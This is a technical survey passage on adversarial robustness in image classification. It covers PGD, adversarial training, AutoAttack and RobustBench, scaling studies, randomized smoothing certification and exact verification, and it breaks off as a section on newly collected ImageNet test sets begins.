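The attack starts from a random change within the budget. It computes the gradient at the current image and moves every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then brings any value more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit, and the attack repeats both steps. As in the linear example, the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so each value moves by the same amount however small its effect. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255, which total 20/255. This is enough to move a value from one end of its permitted range to the other if the attack changes direction on the way.

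Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a single large step of this kind in 2014. One step treats the network as linear over the whole budget, whereas PGD measures the slope again after each small move. PGD can still get stuck, so a harmful change may exist even when the attack fails, and only a proof can rule one out.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made the standard formulation popular in 2017:

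$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the adversary's problem, finding the worst change to each image for a network with parameters θ. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, choosing parameters for which even the worst changes do little harm. In practice, the two alternate:

1. Take a batch of training images and hold the network's parameters fixed.
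2. Run PGD on each image to find a change that raises the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
4. Update the parameters, discard the attacked images and take the next batch.

The third step treats the changes as fixed, although they depend on the parameters. This is justified by Danskin's theorem, under which, given mild conditions, the slope of a maximum is the slope at the point where the maximum occurs. PGD finds that point only approximately, so the justification is approximate too. Training needs new attacked images each time because a change that fools the network at one stage may not fool it a few updates later.

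The search is expensive. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration nine times as costly as an ordinary one. Many recent systems, theirs included, use a variant called TRADES, which minimises

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

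The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises the network when an attack changes its output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the two sets of output probabilities are. A larger β puts more weight on stability under attack.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

PGD needs a useful gradient, and a defence can remove it without moving the nearest error any farther away. For example, a defence could round each colour value to the nearest of 16 levels before classification. A very small change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. The defence then looks perfect, even though a change of 8/255 can push nearly any value over a rounding threshold. Because the levels are 17/255 apart, the network's input then changes by 17/255, about twice as much as the adversary changed the original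 value.

Multiplying a network's final scores by 1,000 has a similar effect. The network's answers don't change, but the computer often rounds the probability of the right answer to exactly 1 and the gradient of the usual loss to zero.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner called this problem obfuscated gradients in 2018. They examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on it. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They attacked defences that use a step such as rounding by running the real step forwards but replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They attacked randomised defences by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Both are adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs for a particular defence. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues,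 2026) lists defensive distillation, feature squeezing, randomisation and input denoising as proposed defences, most of which later failed against adaptive attacks.

A weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is, even when the gradients are sound. Wang and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, with several methods and attacked each resulting model in several ways. One of the methods, MART, is a form of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

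| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 50.34% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 51.88% | 47.62% |
| MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 52.83% | 46.70% |

Under ten steps of PGD, MART leads plain adversarial training by 1.8 points. Under AutoAttack the lead is gone.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

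Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make results depend less on how hard a defence's inventors had tried to break it. It has fixed settings and runs four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists as two automatic versions of PGD, FAB, and Square Attack. FAB searches for the closest point to the original image at which the network's answer changes. Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help the attack, so it needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it.

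One version of PGD raises the usual loss. The other uses a loss that rescaling cannot defeat. If $z_y$ is the network's score for the right answer and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are its highest and third-highest scores, the basic form is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the gradient survives.

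RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every model on its leaderboard. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. In a copy of the leaderboard from late 2020, Madry and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the top model has 65.87%. Four defences from 2019 and 2020, two of them from papers at major conferences, score between 0.00% and 1.35%.

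A defence can defeat a fixed attack such as AutoAttack and still be vulnerable to others. RobustBench therefore excludes models that have generally zero gradients, use randomness in their answers, or run an optimisation while classifying. It also invites other researchers to submit adaptive attacks and records the lowest accuracy found for each model.

### Scaling up adversarial training

By 2023, the best robust accuracy was about 71%, and Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the remaining errors came from a lack of scale. Language model researchers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to predict how a larger run will perform. Bartoldson and colleagues produced the first such laws for adversarial training.

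They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a common architecture for this problem, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make between 5 million and 100 million artificial ones for each run. Seven generator settings gave images of different quality, which they measured by FID, a score of how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones. Lower is better, and theirs ran from 1.65 to 35.54. In the runs behind the laws, almost every image appeared only once, so the results show what each additional image is worth. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images, their main law for the loss can be written as

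$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{q}}{D^{b}}+E\,(1+\text{FID})^{p}.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. The third depends only on image quality, so it remains however large both become. They fitted the basic constants to 40 runs on the best images, then fitted *p* and *q* to runs on three other sets. The formula predicted the loss well on two sets they had held back. It fitted poorly once they included the worst images, so they also tried a more complicated formula, which led to similar conclusions.

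By these laws, the network and the data should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for the number of images. With the same amount of computation as the previous record, a network of 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, about a point higher than the old record, which was set by a network of 267 million parameters. With more computation, training on 500 million samples, drawn partly from 300 million different artificial images, gave a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Another network, trained only on artificial images, reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

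Under the scaling laws, robust accuracy should level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect artificial images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their record network. They put this at roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

The estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method. The formula itself produces a plateau for any positive value of *E*, and converting the predicted loss into an accuracy requires another fitted step. A better training algorithm would have a different curve. The estimate is much more useful as a guide to what this recipe can achieve with more computing power than as a limit on all methods.

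### Images that no longer fit their labels

The plateau could also mean that some attacked images no longer have a right answer. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team named the object in each attacked image and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked images.

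Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Assuming people would recognise all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the plateau from the scaling laws. GPT-4 would have scored 85.31%.

The "about 10%" of attacked images that no longer fit their labels comes from this average human error. Bartoldson and colleagues also counted invalid images by a stricter rule, which accepted an image as valid if two of the four labellers named it correctly or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of those, most labellers made the same mistake as the network because the attack had made the image look like a different object. The rest showed no clear object.

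The limit on pixel changes here is less than a tenth of the one Tramèr and colleagues used when altering handwritten digits, and the invalid images came from an ordinary benchmark run. Attacks on an already robust network seem more likely to change what an image shows. Most meaningless changes don't affect such a network's output, so a successful attack has often changed something a person would notice too.

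Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Most of the network's failures are avoidable, because in about 19% of the test set the attacked image still shows the right object but the network gets it wrong. The exact share of avoidable failures is uncertain because there were only three human labellers, all of whom knew the study's purpose. The human figures are also inflated in one respect, because the attacks targeted the network's weaknesses rather than people's.

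### Claims above 73.71%

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked this network first. MeanSparse, in second place, is the same trained network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be a record. But it falls to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network, under an adaptive attack that replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation, the technique from 2018. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls MeanSparse the most robust model because he uses the AutoAttack figures throughout. His survey of RobustBench covers 98 CIFAR-10 models at this budget, none published after 2024.

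In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report a higher robust accuracy of 76.63%, with a clean accuracy of 86.81%. Their network is never trained on attacked images, and its units behave like coupled oscillators, which tend to synchronise. Because the oscillators start from random states, the model falls outside RobustBench's rules, and the team measured robust accuracy with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws.

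Tests by Habibi and colleagues suggest that their robust accuracy figure of 76.63% is too high. When they tested the oscillator model on attacked images made using an ordinary ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 70.59%. An attack that ignores the model's own gradients should do worse than one that uses them, so this result suggests that the main attack missed errors. Other checks were more reassuring. More PGD steps kept lowering accuracy, and Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack, as it should be when gradients are informative. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure further. Their evidence therefore supports a robust accuracy of at most 70.59%, and the claim of a record is unconfirmed until other researchers have attacked the model.

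The result may still matter if much of it holds up, because the method avoids the extra computation of attacking images during training. But the result is also fragile, since changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% and cut robust accuracy to 0.03%.

### Overfitting and the need for data

Adversarially trained networks often do far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and J. Zico Kolter described how this gap develops in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020). Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. Ordinary training of deep networks can usually continue for much longer without lowering test accuracy.

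Stopping training at the peak improved robustness about as much as most of the more complex training methods of the time. On the 2020 leaderboard, plain adversarial training with early stopping scores 53.42% and TRADES 53.08%, though the first used a network twice as wide at the same depth. Researchers now routinely keep the best version of a network from any point in training, as Wang and colleagues did for the table above. The very large sets of artificial images in the scaling experiments also help prevent overfitting, since a network is unlikely to memorise an image it is trained on only once.

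In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation of why robust accuracy needs so much more data, using a model that Wang and colleagues restate. In a small version of this model, each example consists of 3,072 numbers, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4. The learner multiplies every training example by its label and uses the average as its weights. The adversary may change each number by 0.5.

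| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 2% |
| 4 | practically 100% | about 74% |
| 8 | practically 100% | about 99% |

After one example, each weight is 1 plus a lot of noise. On clean data, the noise largely cancels across 3,072 inputs. The adversary can exploit every weight whatever its sign, so the noise doesn't cancel in an attack. The weights have an average absolute value of 3.3, so the adversary can shift the score by 0.5 × 3.3, or about 1.65 per input, while the useful signal is only 1 per input. More examples reduce the noise in the weights, and so reduce how far the adversary can shift the score.

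Schmidt and colleagues proved that for Gaussian data of this kind, one example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but the number any learning method needs for robust accuracy grows with the number of inputs *d*, at least as fast as √*d*/log *d*. Photographs are not Gaussian, but results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that robustness takes more data. On the 2020 leaderboard, a WideResNet-70-16 trained with extra images has 65.87% robust accuracy, and another trained without them has 57.14%.

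### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on clean images. Bunzel found that the clean accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from architecture, since the average gap is 7.6 points when the comparison is with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust models are still 5.9 points below the best ordinary model.

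Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that some of this loss may be unavoidable. Suppose each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise, and 3,072 weak ones, each equal to 0.05 times the label plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A rule that adds up the weak features is right 99.7% of the time. But an adversary who can change each feature by 0.1 can turn every 0.05 into −0.05, which cuts the rule's accuracy to 0.3%. A rule that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Their theorem implies that, with these numbers, any rule with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

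Researchers dispute whether photographs resemble this example. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that CIFAR-10 images with different labels are well separated. Any image differs from the nearest one with another label by about 54/255 in at least one colour value. Permitted changes could make two images identical only if they differed by no more than 16/255 in every value. So a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on these images, and the loss must come from how networks learn.

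Even if the images in a dataset are far apart, a convincing picture of a different object that isn't in the dataset can lie within 8/255 of a test image, as the invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues show. The conflict is real for those images, but they make up perhaps 7 to 10% of the attacked test set for one network. They leave most of the robust errors unexplained and explain little about the errors on clean images.

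Other evidence suggests that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the training method and the amount of data. The trade-off is clear when both are held fixed. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) varied a parameter that balances the two accuracies on CIFAR-10, and increasing it lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy in two networks. Over the years, however, both accuracies have improved together. Madry and colleagues' network had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, while Bartoldson and colleagues' network had 93.68% and 73.71%.

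Wang and colleagues traced part of the accuracy loss to training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack using a tenth of the budget could make it misclassify. Changing the strength of the attack on these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, but a suitable strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robust accuracy. They concluded that full-strength attacks on borderline images complicate the network's decision boundary for no benefit. Their method, which attacks such images more gently and adds a smoothing term, raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and its robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. The improvement in both shows that standard adversarial training sacrifices some accuracy unnecessarily, but the gain is small compared with the 7.6 points that Bunzel measured.

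### Predictive features that people do not use

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples work because ordinary networks use features like the weak ones in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. On this view, the patterns an adversary adds help to predict labels in natural photographs, although people don't notice them.

In their main experiment, the researchers picked another label at random for each CIFAR-10 training image and altered the image until an ordinary network gave it that label. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog until the network called it a cat, then store it with the label "cat". To a person, almost every label in this training set looks wrong. Yet a new network trained only on it correctly classified about 63% of unaltered test images, where guessing would give 10%. The network could have learned to recognize real cats only from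 the faint patterns added to the training images.

This agrees with what Yin and colleagues found when they trained networks on fine detail almost invisible to people. It also helps to explain why attacks transfer between networks, as the borrowed images did in the tests of the oscillator model, because two networks trained on similar photographs tend to learn the same predictive patterns. And it gives a reason why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, since the training makes a network stop using patterns that help on those images but that an adversary can easily reverse.

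Preetum Nakkiran showed in the same year that this explanation is incomplete. He constructed adversarial examples that fool a network in the usual way but contain no useful information about the new label, so a second network trained on them learned nothing that carried over to ordinary images. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit real patterns in photographs, while others are errors in the function the network learned.

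## Proving robustness by adding random noise

A proof can give a lower limit on a model's robust accuracy that no later attack can reduce, whereas attacks can only give an upper limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such lower limits for full-size ImageNet photographs, which other kinds of certified defence could not handle at the time. Their method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and chooses the most common label.

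The proof applies to changes measured by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Each colour value ranges from 0 to 1. A change of length 1 could take one colour value from darkest to brightest, or move 1,000 of them by about 8/255 each.

### Voting on noisy copies

Let *f* be any classifier and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothed classifier *g* gives the answer that *f* gives most often on noisy copies:

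$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\epsilon)=c\big),\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer a probability of at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the answer of *g* stays the same under every change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

This *R* is the certified radius. Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a deep network, so the procedure estimates them:

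1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how often that answer appears.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the answer with the radius σΦ⁻¹($p_A$). Otherwise, abstain.

The shorter formula in the last step comes from setting $p_B$ to 1 − $p_A$, the most that any other answer could have.

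If σ = 0.5 and *f* returns "hummingbird" for 90,300 of the 100,000 copies, the lower bound is about 0.90. Since Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. If the same share came from only 1,000 copies, the bound would fall to about 0.87 and the radius to about 0.57.

The noisy copies lie far outside this radius. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise of 0.5 moves it by about 0.5 × √150,528, or 194.

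### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

The theorem assumes nothing about *f*, so the proof has to allow for the least favourable classifier that fits the votes. Fix a change δ and imagine an opponent who may design *f* freely, as long as it answers "hummingbird" on 90% of the noisy copies of *x*. The opponent wants as few hummingbirds as possible among the noisy copies of *x* + δ. At a point *z*, the noise around *x* + δ is denser than the noise around *x* by the factor

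$$\exp\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)-\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This factor depends only on how far *z* lies in the direction of δ. The opponent does best by placing all the wrong answers at the points farthest in that direction, where the shift raises their share the most. Those points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹($p_A$) from *x*, and after the shift the share of "hummingbird" answers is still at least

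$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, the leading answer's share of the vote starts at 90%. It is at least 74% after a change of length 0.32, and could fall to 50% at length 0.64. Beyond that length, another answer could win.

Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had earlier proved a smaller radius for the same procedure. Cohen and colleagues showed that the vote probabilities alone cannot justify a radius larger than *R*, because the half-space classifier has the same probabilities and changes its answer just beyond *R*. A particular network may still be robust beyond its certified radius. For example, Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier that gives the same answer everywhere but has a certified radius close to zero at one input.

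### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues is the same relation in the other direction. In their example of a 1% error rate under noise of 0.1, adding pixels makes the random changes larger but leaves the nearest error 0.23 from the original image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a typical noisy copy is about 39 from the original, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer, even though the classifier gets 99% of the noisy copies right.

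High accuracy under random noise is weak evidence of robustness to adversarial changes. For a flat decision boundary to be at distance 1 from an input, the classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 would have to be Φ(−10), which is less than one in 10²³. With a standard deviation of 0.5, an error rate of 2.3% would be enough. This is why smoothing uses noise strong enough to visibly degrade the image.

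If the boundary is curved, the error rate in noise no longer determines the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A classifier that failed on all images more than 38.96 from the clean one, and on no others, would still get 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Conversely, a tiny pocket of errors right beside the clean image would hardly affect the error rate. In a real example from Ford and colleagues, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of copies with noise of 0.08. The flat-boundary formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at only 0.024.

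A weaker conclusion holds for boundaries of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if 1% of the copies with noise of 0.1 are errors, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. This distance is largest when the boundary is flat. The result applies to typical noisy copies, and the clean image may be nearer to an error or much farther from one.

Ford and colleagues also propose testing defences on noisy images as an easy check. They tested several defences that adaptive attacks had already broken, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

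### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius *r* is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least *r*. Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50 they trained on images with the same noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 images and put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier.

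| Noise σ | Method | *r* = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Trained on noise | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | Denoiser first | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Trained on noise | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Denoiser first | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | Trained on noise | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |
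| 1.0 | Denoiser first | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The sudden zeros come from sampling. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the lower bound on that answer's probability is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.81σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.95. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

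Stronger noise certifies larger radii but lowers accuracy at smaller radii and on clean inputs. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 44% for the smoothed version at σ = 1.0. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases the trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each input. The half-space argument assumes the same noise level around *x* and *x* + δ, so the level cannot vary freely, but the paper proves that the guarantee still holds if the level is constant throughout the certified region.

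### Removing the noise before classifying

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) trained a denoiser to clean up each noisy copy before an existing classifier is applied to it. The certificate remains valid because the theorem allows any *f*, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise at many strengths. Diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise, scaling it by √α and adding noise of variance 1 − α, where α falls step by step. Dividing by √α shows that the step matching a noise level σ is the one where

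$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The method scales the noisy image by √α, runs the denoiser once at the corresponding diffusion step and classifies the result. Carlini and colleagues used a publicly available diffusion model and classifier, without retraining either. At a radius of 0.5, their certified accuracy was 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best. The comparison is not quite even, because the classifier was trained on more data than the earlier systems and is 88.6% accurate on clean images.

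Part of the gain comes from training the denoiser on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.5, a classifier was right 60.1% of the time after a denoiser trained only on that level, and 72.3% of the time after one trained on the full range. A single denoising step worked better than the usual process for generating an image, which takes many small steps with fresh noise in between. The single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, whereas the full process adds sharp details that were not in the photograph.

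At a radius of 3, the method certified only 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for an earlier ensemble method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the denoiser adds content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is heavy. The small number of samples probably contributes too, because they used 10,000 noisy copies per image. To certify a radius of 3 at σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence, at most 3 of those 10,000 copies (0.03%) can be classified differently from the majority. With 100,000 copies, the limit would be about 100 (0.1%).

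Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, describe the remaining problem with a short formula. If the true noise is σε and the denoiser estimates it as σε̂, the cleaned image is

$$\hat x = x+\sigma(\epsilon-\hat\epsilon).$$

The same error in estimating the noise ε moves the denoised image four times as far at σ = 1.0 as at σ = 0.25, so the classifier receives images unlike those it learned from. One remedy is to search for noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify and train the classifier on the results. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) instead leaves denoised images with invented content out of training, detecting them by the classifier's low confidence.

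### Results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers claim the best certified accuracy on ImageNet, but the claims depend on which earlier methods they include for comparison. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at a radius of 1.5, better than every baseline it tested, but Carlini and colleagues had already reached 38.1% at that radius. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still lists DensePure, a 2022 method that denoises each copy several times and takes a vote, as the strongest earlier result.

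*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) varies the strength of the noise across the image and reports the highest certified accuracy at large radii.

| Method | *r* = 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with a noise-trained ResNet-50, 2019 | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| One-step diffusion denoising, 2022 | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
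| DensePure, 2022 | 67.0% | – | 42.2% | – |
| Unequal noise, 2025 | 58% | 53% | 50% | 43% |

The unequal-noise method's certified accuracy falls from 65% at radius zero to 43% at a radius of 3, a much gentler decline than in the other smoothing results. Its developers reported these figures themselves. The first thing to check is how the noise pattern is chosen, because a pattern that changes from image to image needs the extra condition proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Small test sets also add uncertainty, since a certified accuracy of 50% measured on 500 images has a standard error of about 2 points.

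*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that going from one vote to five raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images, both for its own method and for DensePure. The extra votes widened the correct answer's lead on images that were already easy.

### Computing time and abstentions

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a graphics card of the time. Giving an answer without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image. Using fewer copies leaves more votes too close to call, as their results at σ = 0.25 show.

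| Noisy copies | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Most of the images on which the classifier abstained with 100 copies were ones it got wrong with 10,000, so these abstentions reduced accuracy only slightly. However, an adversary can make the system abstain by changing an input by slightly less than the certified radius. Such a change cannot alter the true majority, but it can bring the vote too close to even for the system to answer. If a person must handle these inputs, an attacker could create a great deal of work.

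*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the network and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

### Per-pixel limits, blur and fog

A certified Euclidean radius covers a per-pixel budget only if it reaches the corners of the permitted region. If each of *d* colour values may change by up to ε, the corners are ε√*d* from the original image. For CIFAR-10, that distance is 0.43 at a budget of 2/255 and 1.74 at 8/255. For ImageNet at 4/255, it is 6.1. Certifying that radius would take noise with a standard deviation of 1.6, even if all 100,000 noisy copies received the same label.

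Smoothing is competitive at the smallest of these limits, 2/255 per value. Carlini and colleagues, using models trained only on CIFAR-10, certified 63.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, which covers every change within that limit. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists 62.7% for the best method in its comparison that certifies the per-value limit directly. At 8/255, such methods reach about 35%, while the original smoothing method had already fallen to 14% at a radius of 1.5, which is too small to cover every change of up to 8/255 per value.

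Using a different type of noise does not solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that noise can certify a per-pixel budget of ε for every base classifier only if its standard deviation grows at least in proportion to ε√*d* on 99% of the pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that Gaussian noise is already about as good as any noise drawn independently for each pixel.

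Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually swamp the image. Cohen and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. Doubling an image's width and height therefore allows twice the noise and gives twice the radius, which matches the growth in √*d*. Higher resolution need not weaken the per-pixel guarantee, but it does not enlarge it. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 covers a per-pixel budget of only 0.66/255.

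Everyday damage usually falls outside the certified radius. Brightening every colour value of such a photograph by 2/255 is hardly visible, but it moves the image by 3.04, farther than the largest radius in the tables. Blur and fog can move it much farther. A smoothed classifier may still get these images right, but the proof doesn't guarantee it, and training on noise tends to make foggy images harder to classify.

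### Exact verification of small networks

For small networks, a solver can determine whether a network is robust without using random noise. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, applied this approach to networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit is linear while its input stays on one side of zero. If a permitted change could put a unit's input on either side, the solver has to consider both cases, so 30 such units can produce about a billion combinations. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) confirms that the computation this verifier needs grows exponentially with the number of these units.

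Given enough time, the solver finds either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. For one MNIST classifier with a budget of 0.1 per pixel, Tjeng and colleagues found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved robustness for all the others. The proofs apply to the network itself rather than to a vote over noisy copies, and they avoid the 0.1% chance of error from sampling. Their largest networks had a little over 100,000 ReLU units. Such complete verifiers have since become faster, but *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses one only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

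Lipschitz networks need neither sampling nor search. Their layers ensure that the vector of output scores never moves farther than the input does, so if the top score leads by *m*, no change to the input smaller than *m*/√2 can alter the prediction. This constraint limits what a network can learn, and these methods have done poorly on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them up to a billion parameters and improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by 8% at a radius of 1.

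## Newly collected photographs and recordings

Attacks, proofs and corruption benchmarks all start from an image in an existing test set and change it. In use, most inputs are new photographs or recordings made by other people, not altered copies of existing ones. If resistance to added disturbances were a sign of general robustness, models that have it should also lose less accuracy on this new data.

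### ImageNet collected again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested existing models on new versions of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets that differed as little as they could manage from the originals. To build them, they repeated the original process, following its documentation closely. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr, as the original team had, for pictures uploaded in about the same years, then paid crowd workers to select those that showed the named object. The new ImageNet set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000.

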